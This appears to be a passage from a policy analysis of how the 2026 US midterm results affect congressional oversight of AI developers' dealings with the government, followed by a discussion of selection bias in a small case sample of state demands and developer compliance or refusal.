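Developers will have more potential allies in Congress from January 2027. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). Republicans had held the Senate by 53 to 47 (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026).

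The new majorities can investigate the administration, delay nominees and block bills. Committee chairs can demand documents that a senator in the minority can only request, such as the Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies. Elizabeth Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles export controls and the Defense Production Act, so she will probably chair it.

Democrats can't easily pass a law that restrains the president. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and they are 13 votes short in the Senate and about 35 short in the House. The outgoing Congress could also renew the Defense Production Act for years before Democrats take over. If the outgoing Congress passes only another short extension, the new majority could demand limits in return for the next extension.

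The election also produced no clear mandate on AI. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) attributes the result to the cost of living, the war with Iran and the direction of the country. Meanwhile, Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House and coordinate with it when Congress requests information about their work, according to a news item alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. Contractors would still have to obey a valid subpoena, but those hoping for more government work might share less when Congress asks without one.

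### The cases nobody sees

Twelve cases are too few to test six conditions properly. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no case. Ten of the twelve cases are American, and three of those, all from the same year, involve Anthropic or one of its former employees. Someone else could reasonably fill in parts of the table differently.

A worse problem is that quiet compliance usually leaves no record. Suppose officials make 100 demands. Developers quietly accept 80 and publicly refuse 20, and the state wins half of the public disputes. A researcher who sees only those disputes will conclude that the state succeeds 50% of the time, when it actually succeeds 90%. These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows the real ones.

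The bargaining model predicts that court cases will be an unrepresentative sample of disputes. A developer that expects to lose usually gives in before anyone outside hears about it, and an official with a hopeless case may drop the demand after one phone call. The disputes that reach court are more likely to be ones both sides think they can win, so they are weak evidence about ordinary requests.

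Quiet refusals are also missing, so the state's true success rate could be lower than in the example. If officials had quietly dropped 30 of the 80 demands that seemed to end in compliance, the state would have succeeded 60% of the time. Public refusals are probably over-represented, though, because developers have a strong reason to hide compliance from customers and staff and may want credit for refusing.

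This makes the effect of publicity especially hard to judge, because researchers can compare public disputes only with secret ones that later became public. Yahoo's name stayed secret for years, and a similar order to an AI developer in 2026 could still be secret.
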